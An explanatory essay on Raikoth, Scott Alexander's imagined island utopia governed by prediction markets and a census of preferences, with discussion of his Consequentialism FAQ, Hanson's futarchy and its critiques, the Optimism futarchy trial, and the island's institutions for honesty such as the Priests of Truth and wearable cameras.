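# Raikoth: Scott Alexander's imagined utopia and its institutions

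## What is Raikoth, and what was raikoth.net?

Raikoth is an imaginary island state that the blogger Scott Alexander began building around 1999 and described to readers of Slate Star Codex in May 2013. Alexander, a pseudonymous American psychiatrist born in 1984, wrote that blog and its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He first posted as "Yvain" on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Scott Alexander* (2022), he studied philosophy as an undergraduate and graduated from medical school in Cork, Ireland, in 2012.

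The island has cities, languages and a religion, but readers argued mostly about its government. Computers work out what the citizens want, prediction markets estimate what each proposed law would do, and the proposals that score best become law. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. When a contract that pays one dollar if a bridge opens by June trades at 70 cents, the traders are in effect estimating a 70% chance that it will. Economists call the design of such institutions mechanism design, which means setting rules so that people who pursue their own ends still produce the result the designer wants. Often the rules must solve a coordination problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had made an agreement. A standard example is fishing crews who each catch as much as they can and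 together empty the sea.

Alexander also used the name for raikoth.net, a personal website that held long essays and some short stories.

### Micras

A constructed world, or conworld, is an imagined place with its own geography, history, languages and institutions. Tolkien built his more or less alone, but Raikoth is on a shared one, the planet Micras. Alexander described its origins in *Things I Learned By Spending Five Thousand Years In An Alternate Universe* (2013). In high school, he and some friends decided to start their own country. When this proved unrealistic, they role-played one instead, and as more people joined over the internet, the game grew into a planet with hundreds of participants. They agreed that one real day would count as one year on Micras. Alexander wrote the post to mark the turn of the year 5000, which puts the beginning in 1999.

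Most participants develop a country, province or island and then join it to larger states. There is no rulebook, and in Alexander's account the king of a country is whoever can persuade others to call him king and follow his orders. A country's territory is whatever land the other players accept that it has. Anyone may claim to have a billion nuclear bombs, but everyone else will ignore the claim and think less of the person who made it. A participant called ari wrote in the comments that players had tried several systems for refereeing wars and had not liked any of them much. If a country declares that it has no interest in fighting, ari wrote, "everyone except the village idiot" leaves it alone.

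None of this carries power in the real world, but Alexander thought it had taught him a good deal about politics. After holding the throne of Shireroth, the empire to which Raikoth belonged, he recommended the office of Steward instead, because it controls most things and attracts less blame. He also found that a rival would often accept a grand title with little power while someone else took a dull one that controlled the army and the economy. Alexander used Raikoth to imagine a government that depended far less on persuasion and status, which settled almost everything on Micras.

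Some of the ideas also came from the game. A fellow player, the "Duke of Straylight", introduced Alexander to the rationalist community around LessWrong and to the work of Robin Hanson, the economist best known for championing prediction markets.

### From private project to public posts

Alexander at first called the island Hyperborea. He told a reader that he dropped the name mostly because it reminded people of Conan the Barbarian. The Micras community wiki article *Raikoth*, which mixes the island's fictional history with the real history of the game, connects the new name to a change of purpose. Hyperborea had been a power within Shireroth, and on 1 January 2003 it absorbed the rest of its duchy. Alexander later wanted a cultural project instead, so the island became a county with a single player and took the name Raikoth.

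From then on, according to the wiki, Raikoth's culture changed every few years to match Alexander's current idea of a utopia. The wiki describes what seems to be an earlier form of the government, in which people or organisations called oracles forecast events and gained influence by being right. The Raikoth that most readers know is therefore one version of a society that Alexander kept revising.

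Alexander published that version on 6 May 2013, in *Raikoth: Laws, Language, and Society*, after what he called thirteen years of work. He wrote that he had never shown the island to anyone outside the small circle of conworlders. Posts on its cities, land, history and religion followed within days, and by 15 May there were enough for an index. Some of the expansion came from readers' questions. When they asked about marriage and corrupt priests, Alexander answered briefly and said that each topic might deserve a post.

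Alexander confirmed to a regular visitor that the header image of his blog, Slate Star Codex, came from Raikoth's coat of arms, which shows an open book. He turned the star grey to make it a "slate star" and started the book's text with a red N for the sake of an anagram, since "Slate Star Codex" contains every letter of "Scott Alexander" except the N.

### The island and its religion

Raikoth is at about the latitude of Iceland, is about the size of Great Britain and has some 8 million people. Long ago it ceded sovereignty to a mainland empire in return for almost complete self-government. Alexander calls the empire Sxiro in these posts, but it is evidently Shireroth. When the emperor insisted on a written constitution, the islanders wrote a single sentence: "In all situations, the government of Raikoth will take the normatively correct action."

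Alexander explains the island's origins by analogy in *Raikoth: History, Religion* (2013). He imagines that Nero exiles the philosopher Seneca instead of killing him, and that Seneca and the other Stoics sail off to found a virtuous colony but run aground on Greenland, where the inhabitants take them for gods. Seneca begins to organise an ideal state, but he becomes far more interested in the local shamanism and wanders off into the tundra. His society falls into civil war until he returns as a prophet, having climbed a holy volcano and talked to God. In the wiki's version, the prophet is a holy man named Kadmi Rachumion, who wins the throne by persuading the volcano's masters, the island's two gods Truth and Beauty, to end an eruption.

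Truth covers whatever objectively exists, and the islanders associate it with winter, stars and mathematics. Beauty covers feelings, hopes and meaning, and is associated with summer, roses and music. The islanders see the world as a muddle of the two and God as their perfect combination. Humans combine them through science, art and trying to live well. A believer can look at anything from either side, including the religion itself. From the side of Truth, it is a useful metaphor that keeps people healthy and holds communities together, while from the side of Beauty, the gods are real persons who receive prayers and sacrifices. Confusing Truth with Beauty is close to heresy, so believers may not believe something because they wish it were true, or call something just or beautiful merely because it is so.

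Alexander meant this theology to justify the state. The computer systems that govern the island, called Angels, divide their work the same way: one tries to determine what policies will do, another records what people value, and the rest of the machinery combines the two. Three priesthoods, of Truth, Beauty and Joy, have the same division.

A reader called Fnord worried that all this amounted to "institutionalized doublethink". Alexander had written that the holy volcano protects the state both spiritually and practically, by supplying cheap geothermal power. Fnord asked what would happen to the doctrine if the volcano went extinct or someone invented cheap fusion. In the religion's own terms, the doctrine would survive, because a statement made from the side of Beauty never depended on the power supply. But Alexander's example invites the confusion of religious and factual claims that his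 islanders forbid, and 8 million people seem unlikely to keep them apart more reliably than he did. Another reader, Deiseach, asked why the Good was missing from the traditional trio of the true, the good and the beautiful. The first post has an answer of sorts. In Raikoth, "good" is a technical term, which a holy book called the Risurion-silk defines as whatever increases a particular combination of everyone's preferences.

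Alexander is not religious in any ordinary sense. He told one commenter that he liked religion very much "except for the part where it's wrong", and cited studies linking belief to better health and more charitable giving. He also liked it for a practical reason. Much of government consists of getting people to agree on common rules and keep to them, and he found that calling the rules holy writ helped.

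### raikoth.net and the Consequentialism FAQ

The website was older than the public posts about the island. It was running by 2011, when Alexander used it for a draft of his Consequentialism FAQ. Readers then also knew him for an FAQ against libertarianism. RobbBB's reading list *The Library of Scott Alexandria* (2015) includes the Consequentialism FAQ among Alexander's best work, and a commenter there directed people to raikoth.net for his short stories. Much of Alexander's writing from those years is now hard to find. His LiveJournal posts disappeared, which one reader understood to be his own choice, and in May 2019 RobbBB replaced the list's broken links with archived copies.

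The FAQ is the best guide to the moral theory behind the island. Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Utilitarianism is the version that adds up the welfare or preferences of everyone affected. Alexander announced the draft on LessWrong in *Consequentialism FAQ* (2011), saying that many essays explained these views but few tried to convert anyone. The draft was 25 pages long and written for intelligent people with little background in philosophy.

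Alexander based his case for consequentialism on two intuitions, that morality should make a difference to the real world and that other people matter. He argued that only consequentialism satisfies both. To illustrate the first, he imagined a mathematician who proves that it is moral to wear green on Saturdays, even though it makes no difference to anyone whether you do. He expected readers not to care about the proof, and if they don't, they already think that a moral rule needs some connection to people's welfare. From there he argued for giving other people's interests equal weight and for choosing whichever action leads to the better state of the world. He treated rights as rules of thumb that usually produce good results, but that a society may override when they don't, as governments do when they force landowners to sell land for a railway.

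The longest reply came from the LessWrong user Vladimir_M, who thought the argument left out its hardest step. Maximising total welfare requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss and adding them up. Alexander admitted he had dismissed this problem by saying that economists had some ideas about it. Vladimir_M answered that a believer might as well say that theologians have some ideas about whether God exists.

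They also disagreed over the trolley problem, in which pushing a fat man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Vladimir_M argued against pushing by appealing to Schelling points, the conspicuous lines that people converge on without negotiating. On this view, the ban on unprovoked killing is one of the most serious of these lines. People can live together only because they trust strangers to respect it without calculating whether a killing would be worthwhile, so someone who does calculate is dangerous even when the calculation is correct. Alexander largely accepted this. He said he had wanted to show that certain arguments against pushing were bad, and he promised to add that game theory might change the correct answer.

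Vladimir_M and Alexander did not persuade each other on politics. Vladimir_M called it utopian to expect objective policy advice from economists and statisticians, and pointed to central planning as the last great scheme of that kind. He argued that experts' findings become distorted once power depends on them. Alexander replied that economists now agree that central planning fails, and that rejecting a policy because it fails is itself a consequentialist argument. That is logically correct, but it doesn't answer the worry about corrupted experts. His more interesting answer was that policy disputes are partly about facts, which prediction markets could settle, and partly about values, on which "serious experimental philosophy" might make some progress. Raikoth's government rests on the same division. Alexander still planned to cut much of the political section, and to mention prediction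 markets more prominently so that readers would not conclude that he was "obviously flaming mad".

He never found a neat way to add up people's preferences. In April 2013, he wrote that he had once expected the single word "utilitarianism" to give him a whole moral system. Instead, he wrote, "I basically have to enter in all my moral intuitions by hand." He added, in the same remarks, reprinted in the Nintil blog's *The Ethics of Scott Alexander*, that he would compromise on his own morals for the sake of a community whose members all accepted one system and could act as if it were objective. Raikoth appeared on his blog within weeks, and its people have made that compromise. Their logician-monks needed millennia to write the book on how to add up preferences.

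### How seriously Alexander meant it

Alexander did not offer the island as a political programme. In the first post he described himself as a "small-c conservative" who was wary of large changes, because the radical alternatives are untested in a modern society and a failure could bring down civilisation. Raikoth, by contrast, "makes the worst extremist look sane", he wrote, and parts of it were amateurish and unfinished. He said he was publishing it partly out of boredom and partly in the hope of silencing people who found his politics dull. A reader called Platypus asked whether he would recommend that real countries treat dissenters as the island does, by requiring them to accept the system or leave. Another reader replied, but Alexander did not.

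Yet Alexander had put thirteen years into Raikoth, and he wore a silver spiral around his neck, as the island's priests do. He also took criticism of the design seriously. When Nate Gabriel suggested that fanatics could sway the government's calculations by committing in advance to rebel, Alexander replied "Good catch" after checking his notes and finding that the island's holy book had no chapter on decision theory.

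## How does Raikoth choose its laws?

Anyone in Raikoth may suggest a law, and it takes effect if a calculation places it in the best available set of policies. The holy book, the Risurion-silk, defines "best" by combining everyone's preferences into one utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of society and gives higher numbers to those the citizens prefer on the whole. The islanders use "God" to mean the greatest possible goodness, so they regard the book as an incarnation of God and believe that a policy that raises the number brings the world closer to God.

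Alexander gave no formula for the function. A reader called Wergeldt thought this skipped the main difficulty. Wergeldt argued that anyone who could write the Risurion-silk would have found humanity's utility function, and might as well use it to build a benevolent artificial intelligence instead of a state.

### The Angels and the Archangel

In *Raikoth*, Alexander gives the rest of the work to the Angels, which long ago replaced a parliament of representatives from the nine cities. The Angel of Salience sets the agenda. It receives thousands of suggestions a day, from fishermen and high priests, on anything from tax relief to an invasion. Citizens and experts vote them up or down, and votes count for more if they come from people with a better record of past success. Alexander doesn't define success, but he presumably means having backed proposals that turned out well. Votes can only earn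 a proposal a closer look, but they still matter a great deal because heavily downvoted proposals are never considered further.

The Angel of Evidence, a network of linked prediction markets, forecasts what each surviving proposal would do. Both islanders and large mainland financial firms can trade in the markets. The government subsidises them heavily so that well-informed traders can make money even on questions that few other people want to bet on. According to legend, the markets once predicted to the day how long a centuries-long rebellion would last.

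The Angel of Preference takes census and survey answers from every citizen and applies the functions in the Risurion-silk to produce a weight for each kind of effect. It can compare saving three people from poverty with a 6% cut in water pollution in a particular fjord, or with the birth of one more child in a particular town. The Archangel then uses these weights to score the forecast effects of each proposal. The set of mutually compatible policies with the best score becomes law.

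In an invented example, the markets forecast that policy A would lift 90 people out of poverty and raise pollution by 4 points. If the weights are +2 per person and −30 per point, policy A scores (90 × 2) − (4 × 30) = +60. If the citizens minded pollution more and its weight were −50, the same forecast would give 180 − 200 = −20, and the policy would fail. The break-even weight is −45. Two islanders can agree about what policy A would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it, and the census settles that disagreement.

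Suppose the weight is still −30 and there are two more policies, B and C, which score +50 and +45. Both conflict with A, which would use up the land they need, but they don't conflict with each other. A has the highest single score, but if scores add, B and C together reach +95 and become law instead. If B and C would both create jobs for the same 40 people, however, adding their scores counts some of the benefit twice, and the Archangel needs a separate forecast for the pair. Twenty proposals can form more than a million combinations, so a real version would need a way to choose which ones the markets should price.

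The Archangel may order almost anything. It can make a city move, strike down a religious doctrine or tell every citizen to give some opals to an engineering company that will build a bridge. It has no ministries, so its orders go to ordinary citizens and to bodies that exist for other reasons, such as the priesthoods, private companies and a chivalric military order that makes arrests and fights wars. None of these thinks of itself as "the government", except possibly the priests who maintain the Angels and adjust their algorithms. The system has no class of people who make the decisions but keeps all the power to coerce, and one of Alexander's imaginary scholars calls it a "totalitarian anarchy".

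### The earlier design on the Micras wiki

MicrasWiki's *Raikoth Autonomous Region* appears to contain an older version. According to a note on the page, the passages in italics are Alexander's text, though editors may update them to suit the game. The account of the government is very probably his, since it is in the first person and its writer admits to "assuming the existence of an entire utilitarian science". The introduction, which places the region inside a state called the Benacian Union, evidently comes from other players.

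In this version, a computerised census records how much each citizen values things like lives, wilderness, historic preservation and traditions relative to one another. Computers correct the answers for known biases, give extra weight to citizens who understand utility functions, and average the results. Forecasts also come from the whole population, but people state their predictions and how confident they are instead of trading contracts. Predictions from people with better records count for more. The best forecasters may leave their jobs and move to the capital, Tala, to forecast professionally in a College of Experts, whose predictions have even more weight.

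Alexander's example is a decision about joining a war. The forecasters estimate the chance of victory, the number of islanders who would die and the stability of the enemy's postwar government. If these estimates imply that war would raise the utility function, the island declares war. City councils write the proposals and decide how to enter them into the calculation, which gives politicians a role that the Angel of Salience later took from them. The wiki's main article, *Raikoth*, has yet another version, in which priests compile databases of the population's values, with exchange rates between material and philosophical goods.

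The older design also let the Priests of Beauty step in and fix a result that was "mathematically perfect but just plain wrong", for reasons too specific or too human for the calculation, as long as they did not abuse the power. The 2013 post has no such safeguard. Adding one would be hard, because "good" in that version means whatever increases the function, so a correct calculation cannot give a wrong answer. The older rule looks wiser, though it leaves open who decides when the priests have abused their power.

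### Hanson's futarchy

Both versions of Raikoth separate what people want from what will happen. Robin Hanson had already designed a form of government around that separation, which he called futarchy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), first written in 2000, Hanson argues that democracies often fail to collect information that somebody in society has, while speculative markets collect it very well. He therefore proposes that voters say what they want and speculators say how to get it.

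In Hanson's manifesto *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and later oversee how it is measured. They might start with gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality or the environment. Traders then bet on what welfare would be if a proposal passed and what it would be if the proposal failed. If the first estimate is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law. Bets on the option not chosen are cancelled and refunded.

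Futarchy leaves more of politics in place than Raikoth does. Voters who dislike the welfare measure can elect representatives who will change it, whereas the islanders can only answer the census. Hanson's traders forecast welfare as a whole, while traders in Raikoth forecast separate effects, which the Angel of Preference then scores. A trader in Raikoth can therefore profit from knowing about fish stocks without knowing how much anyone cares about fish. But the score leaves out any effect that nobody thought to list.

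Hanson's basic rule also considers proposals one at a time. In the invented example, policy A would pass if it came up first. Replacing it with B would then lose 10 points and replacing it with C would lose 15, so A would stay in place until somebody proposed B and C as a package. The Archangel's search for the best set avoids this dependence on order but requires many more forecasts.

### Do the prices show what a policy would cause?

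A called-off bet shows what traders expect to happen if a policy is adopted. That may differ from what the policy would cause, because its adoption can be evidence about other things that affect the outcome. Anders_H made this objection in a 2015 LessWrong post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight stated it more fully in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board hates him and may want to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company. Traders therefore expect a low share price if he is fired, even though the dismissal itself would help.

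Dynomight argued that letting the market decide would not solve the problem, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher-priced contract, pay a dollar for heads and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B if the truth about it may come out before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

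Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market and revealed the truth about B 24 hours before the close. Traders had priced B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but by the close the prices reflected the real odds. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that the bias was real but argued that it arises only if traders set a price, then new information appears, and then someone uses that information to decide. Organisers can prevent this by letting insiders trade and announcing the decision just before they make it. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option. Hanson's reply deals well with the coin example, although he has a stake in the argument. A cryptocurrency group that promotes futarchy hired him as a paid adviser in February 2025, according to CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as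 Adviser* (2025).

It deals less well with information that is spread among the traders themselves. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* illustrates this with a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which everyone knows would be a slight waste. If traders believe that the market approves such things only when the economy is strong, they will expect welfare to be higher if the bull is approved than if it is rejected, so it gets built. Conversely, a bailout could be rejected because approving it would signal a crisis. These examples require traders to share a belief about what approval means, and nobody has shown that such beliefs would be common. But once one had formed, a trader who ignored it would lose money.

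Random decisions can weaken the link between a policy and the conditions that led to it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggested rejecting about 5% of winning proposals at random, which would give reliable estimates of what happens after rejection but not after adoption. Deciding 5% of all proposals by coin flip would also do little. If the market approves the bull 90% of the time in good conditions, the coin flips lower that only to (0.95 × 90%) + (0.05 × 50%) = 88%. Settling bets only when a coin flip made the decision would give traders a reason to price the policy's own effects, but it invites manipulation. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic*, 1% of contract awards are random and officials otherwise follow the market 80% of the time. A bad contractor could risk nearly 160 times the contract's value on propping up its own price and still break even on average, because it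 would seldom have to pay for its bets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) recounts that Othman and Sandholm showed that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by making the worse option win.

Raikoth meets part of Hanson's requirement, since no official with private motives intervenes between the markets and the decision. The census could still distort the forecasts. In a hard winter, people's answers might put more weight on food, leading the Archangel to adopt a relief programme. Traders who had not seen those answers would take the programme's adoption as a sign of hunger, and might forecast more hunger with relief than without it. Publishing the weights before trading closed would help. Alexander did not discuss this problem in 2013, but in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026 he called it the "fatal flaw" of conditional markets and proposed a partial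 workaround.

The cryptocurrency project Optimism ran a real trial between March and June 2025. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters traded with play money to choose five of 22 projects for grants, while a committee chose five from the same list. The aim was to increase deposits on Optimism's family of linked blockchains over 84 days. The market and the committee agreed on two projects. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's, mostly because of one project that the committee had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The market also chose the worst performer of all the projects selected. A commenter who seems to have sat on the committee complained that its members had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, but Optimism replied that the committee had been free to run its usual process.

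The forecasts were far too high. Traders predicted growth of about $239 million for the five winners, but the same commenter estimated that the real figure was about $31 million. This may be because the traders used play money and lost nothing by exaggerating. In Optimism's follow-up, the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the grants at first seemed to have increased deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. Optimism had asked forecasters how much a project would grow with a grant, not how much growth the grant would add, so a high price could simply mean that the project was already doing well. Twenty-two projects are too few to settle the argument, but the trial gives no evidence that markets can identify a policy's effects, as the Archangel requires.

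### Threats, dissent and secession

Even if the forecasts were perfect, people could sway the calculation with threats. If Nate Gabriel's fanatics threatened a revolt that would do 100 points of damage, policy A's score would fall from +60 to −40. Alexander admitted that the holy book had left out decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, including when others can predict its choices. He hoped that the islanders had not made the same mistake, and that the Angels had publicly committed to ignoring or punishing anyone who threatened rebellion.

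If the fanatics believe that commitment, they gain nothing by making the threat. But the Angels would have to distinguish threats from honest forecasts. Suppose policy A would ruin a fishing town and its people would revolt out of desperation. The revolt is a real harm caused by the policy, so ignoring it makes the forecast worse, but counting it rewards any group that can pass for desperate.

Gabriel also pointed out that many people aren't utilitarians. If a perfectly reliable source told Americans that segregated schools would increase utility, many sane people would still oppose segregation. Alexander distinguished between islanders who think the Risurion-silk combines preferences in the wrong way and those who reject the whole idea of combining them. Philosophers on the island have debated the method for eight hundred years. Supporters of a rival book, the Dragumve-silk, once became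 so influential that they were given a colony to try it in, and the dispute faded when the colony did no better. People who reject the whole idea get a polite suggestion to leave and an offer to pay for the move. If protesters became disruptive, the police would clear them away "very quickly and mercilessly".

A commenter called Mary objected that people born on the island had never agreed to its principles, and that those who wanted an experimental society should be the ones to move. Alexander answered that her argument would rule out any such community lasting more than a generation, even with 99% support. In his view, "everyone already lives in intentional societies, they're just very poorly designed", and they lack exit rights, the freedom and practical means to leave. This is a fair defence of offering people a way out, but it doesn't answer the point about segregation, that the calculation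 could be wrong. Exit rights also distort the census, because it loses the unfavourable answers of dissenters who leave, and the system's measured success rises without any improvement in its laws.

Whole regions might also want to leave. A reader called Platypus supposed that the cities of Kalen and Anshir paid heavily to support the capital, and argued that they could secede, apply the Risurion-silk among themselves and be better off. If Raikoth owed nothing to poor countries abroad, Platypus asked, why did Anshir owe anything to Tala? Alexander replied that a chapter of the holy book covers the best size for a moral community. Smaller groups share more values, but larger groups can get more done, and he considered an island whose people all follow one book a natural unit. He added that the government would fight a war to prevent secession, and that everybody knew it.

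He also denied that Tala needed subsidies, since pilgrims had made it rich. He was not sure why the cities redistributed so little wealth among themselves and said he would have to think about it. The wiki's *Raikoth* partly contradicts him, since in that article Tala grows no food and either buys it from the other cities or takes it as tax. The same article describes a treaty that allows the island to secede from the empire whenever it likes, a right that Alexander's reply denies to the island's own cities.

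### Exaggerated preferences

Michael Vassar asked whether anyone ever tried to take over "by becoming a Utility monster". The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Alexander did not reply, but another reader thought nobody could become a utility monster with roughly modern technology.

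An islander who isn't a monster could still gain extra influence by claiming strong feelings on the census. Suppose that, for policy A, the computers simply average the weights that 100 citizens report. If all of them report their true weight of −30 per point of pollution, A passes with +60. If ten who live near the proposed site report −190 instead, the average falls to −46 and A fails with −4, so ten people have overruled the other ninety. The ninety could exaggerate in the other direction next time, and after a few rounds the census would mostly measure how much people were willing to exaggerate.

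A fixed budget of points would limit the damage from exaggeration, since anyone who claimed to care enormously about pollution would have fewer points left for schools or hospitals. People could still overstate their views on close questions and save points on those that looked settled. In the markets, a trader who makes a false forecast loses money when the facts come in, but no later event can show that someone cared less about a river than they claimed. The census described on the wiki may make the problem worse, because it gives extra weight to citizens who understand utility functions, who are also best able to work out how much to exaggerate.

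## How does Raikoth keep its people and officials honest?

Raikoth tries hard to prevent most kinds of dishonesty, though nobody can check whether an islander has exaggerated on the census. Political debate must take place in a language where speakers have to say how sure they are. Priests who may never lie settle questions of fact, and officials wear cameras. The state also tries to raise citizens who need less watching.

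### Kadhamic

According to the first *Raikoth* post, political arguments early in the island's history were endless and hostile. Some islanders blamed ordinary language, which makes it easy to confuse facts, values and pleasant slogans. Their logician-monks invented a more precise language, Kadhamic, and the government banned political discussion in any other. Alexander counted it as a benefit that the ban silenced anyone not intelligent enough to learn Kadhamic. These people still answer the census, but they can't argue publicly about a law that affects them.

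Alexander told a reader that he wasn't qualified to invent a perfect language, but he listed some rules for one. Every assertion needs a probability, either a number or a rough grade such as "near-certain". Every plural needs a quantifier, so nobody can say "Atheists break the law" without adding "all", "most", "at least one" or "a disproportionate number". The verb's form shows the kind of evidence, from hearsay to a randomised trial. "Should" always needs an "if", and there is no verb "to be". Moral words can refer only to what raises or lowers the functions in the Risurion-silk.

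Suppose an islander wants to say, "Foreigners are noisy, so we should keep them out." In Kadhamic, this would become something like "According to hearsay, a disproportionate number of foreigners probably break the noise limit. In my opinion, we should probably keep all foreigners out if we want less noise in Tala." The speaker has admitted to relying on gossip and to wanting to exclude quiet foreigners along with noisy ones. Anyone who cares more about trade than noise can also see that the argument gives them no reason to agree.

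Mary objected that the rule about "should" makes it impossible to state a moral demand. In Kadhamic, you can say that people who don't want to kill anyone should not fire guns out of the window, but she wanted to say that you shouldn't kill people even if you want to. Another reader, Aris Katsaris, suggested conditions such as "if you are a good person" or "if you follow the ten commandments", which would at least reveal the speaker's moral theory. Mary answered that someone could then ask why they should be good, and the reply would need another "if", and so on forever.

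Alexander did not respond. On the island, the regress presumably ends at the Risurion-silk's definition of "good". But then a critic who thinks it wrong to combine preferences at all can't say so in Kadhamic, because that would take a moral word the language doesn't have. Critics can still say that the book combines preferences in a way most people would reject, since that is a factual claim about people.

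A reader called Gilbert predicted that real speakers would turn Kadhamic into a normal language within a week. They would still have the thoughts its inventors wanted to exclude, and would leave out the compulsory markers until the mistakes stopped sounding wrong. Alexander doubted this, because the islanders have an everyday language for everything else. He also suggested a "parser", a program to check essays against the grammar. Gilbert replied that phrases would then acquire unofficial meanings, and "by personal experience" could become a formula that nobody analysed. He added that if the program enforced meanings too, the government would just be banning ideas, which it could do in any language.

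Gilbert is probably right about speech that nobody checks, since a liar can call a doubtful claim "near-certain" in perfect Kadhamic. A stated probability is harder to make meaningless if someone records how often the speaker's 90% claims come true. Raikoth keeps such records for one group, the Priests of Truth.

### The Priests of Truth

Raikoth uses prediction markets to answer large questions of fact, but they are not worth the trouble for deciding in court whether one man hit another. Such questions come up dozens or hundreds of times a day, and they go to priests trained to judge almost as well as a market. Candidates must show near-perfect calibration, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They are tested by competing with a market whose prices they can't see and by judging old cases whose answers the examiners already know.

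The *Raikoth* post on corruption describes the priests' careers. Some become judges, some predict whether offenders will reoffend, and some choose sperm and eggs for the state's fertility programme. Others work privately and charge couples a fee to estimate how likely they are to be together at fifty. Every forecast goes into a central database, which compares the priest's accuracy with that of other priests, markets, algorithms and the client's own guess. The order expels anyone who can't beat chance or a very simple model. Mediocre priests end up in minor posts or tiny settlements in the Cold Waste, and the best advise the government or become High Priests of whole cities.

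Alexander gives no scoring formula, but a common one squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. If a priest gives a marriage an 80% chance, a market gives it 60% and the marriage lasts, the priest scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the market 0.4² = 0.16. Such scores are less reliable when the forecast affects what happens next. If a priest wrongly predicts that an offender will strike again, the offender stays in exile and nobody discovers the mistake, so a priest could be too harsh for years and keep an excellent score.

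Priests of Truth also swear never to tell the slightest lie. They believe that good forecasters must learn not to lie to themselves, and that nobody can learn this while still lying to others. A reader called "cool rich guy" believed the opposite, and linked to an argument that people who feel obliged to say what they believe become afraid of believing anything awkward.

Deiseach raised a problem discussed by St Augustine, whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Deiseach asked why these priests may never lie if lying is sometimes right, and why everyone else may lie if it is always wrong. Alexander answered that it is useful to have a few people whose reports everyone can trust, and that somebody else can hide Anne Frank. Deiseach then asked what would stop a clever priest from reasoning their way to an exception. A commenter called g compared the vow to the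 celibacy of Catholic priests, saying that an absolute rule is easier to keep and easier for outsiders to trust.

If a priest lies, the islanders throw the offender into the crater of Ianakve, their sacred volcano. They impose death on nobody else, though other criminals may choose it over exile. Max objected that the harsher a punishment is, the more reluctant an offender's colleagues will be to enforce it. Alexander, defending what he called his "younger self's decision", said the rule aimed at "trust rather than trustworthiness". People in a dispute will have more confidence in a mediator who risks the volcano than in one who risks prison, even if prison would work better. This is an odd aim for an order devoted to truth. If Max is right, the rule makes the islanders trust their priests more while making it easier for a priest who lies to escape punishment.

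### A case with a Third Eye

The Third Eye is a small wearable camera that the government provides. It records pictures, video and conversation at random times, gives no sign of when it is on, and uploads the recordings to an encrypted central database. Only the wearer knows the master password, which can generate a separate password for each day. A daily password unlocks that day's recordings without revealing the master password.

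Suppose a fisherman is accused of assaulting a rival on the evening of 3 March. A Priest of Truth hears the testimony and judges the case before anyone knows whether a camera recorded anything. The fisherman then releases his password for 3 March. Another priest, who helps run the database, watches the recordings and answers the court's question with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". This priest swears never to discuss the recordings further without the fisherman's consent. If the fisherman spent the evening in bed with his best friend's wife, the court learns only that he did not commit the assault. The answer also shows whether the first priest judged correctly, which helps train judges for cases that no camera recorded.

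A quick crime may fall between recordings. If the camera is on a tenth of the time, it has a 10% chance of catching any one brief bribe, but an official who takes 20 bribes has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never being recorded taking one. A reader called Peng pointed out that the court also needs to know which day to ask about. If an accusation of bribery had no date, an official might have to release several years of recordings. Alexander agreed this was a problem. He hoped officials would be afraid to ask for bribes, since the person they asked would have a recording of it. He thought an official who hinted at a bribe by winking and saying a proposal had "something missing" might get away with it in an American court, but not before a Priest of Truth.

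Ordinary citizens can choose whether to wear a Third Eye, but police officers, Priests of Truth and anyone else who takes a position of power must wear one. The rule that nobody has to disclose a password is "sacrosanct", but people treat a wearer's refusal in a criminal case as "an obvious admission of guilt", so a wearer who faces a charge must open the recordings or expect a conviction. Someone who never wore a camera avoids this choice, but as more people wear one for their own protection, anyone without one will start to look suspicious.

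Refusing to release a recording is evidence of guilt, but weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose 100 people who wear cameras face charges, and 60 of them are guilty. Of the guilty, 36 refuse to release their recordings and 24 release them, gambling that the camera was off. Of the 40 innocent people, 36 release theirs and four refuse because they have something else to hide. Since 36 of the 40 people who refused are guilty, a well-calibrated priest should put the chance of guilt at 90% for each of them. A court that treats every refusal as a confession will also convict the four innocent people who refused.

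An American court has ruled against using a refusal in this way. The Utah Attorney General's *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) describes how police arrested Alfonso Valdez for kidnapping, robbery and assault and obtained a valid warrant for his phone, but couldn't unlock it because he would not disclose the passcode. Prosecutors invited the jury to hold his refusal against him, and the jury convicted him. In *State v. Valdez* (2023), the Utah Supreme Court held that the prosecutors had violated his constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. The court treated disclosing a passcode to police as a form of testimony, according to EFF's *Utah Supreme Court Upholds Right to Refuse to Tell Cops Your Passcode* (2023). EFF, a digital rights group, had filed a brief supporting that view.

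Deiseach made a similar objection to the Third Eye, calling the principle "guilty until proven innocent". An innocent person might refuse to share the footage because the camera had been on in the bathroom. Alexander replied that he would rather let one stranger, sworn to secrecy, see someone in the bathroom than let a murderer go free.

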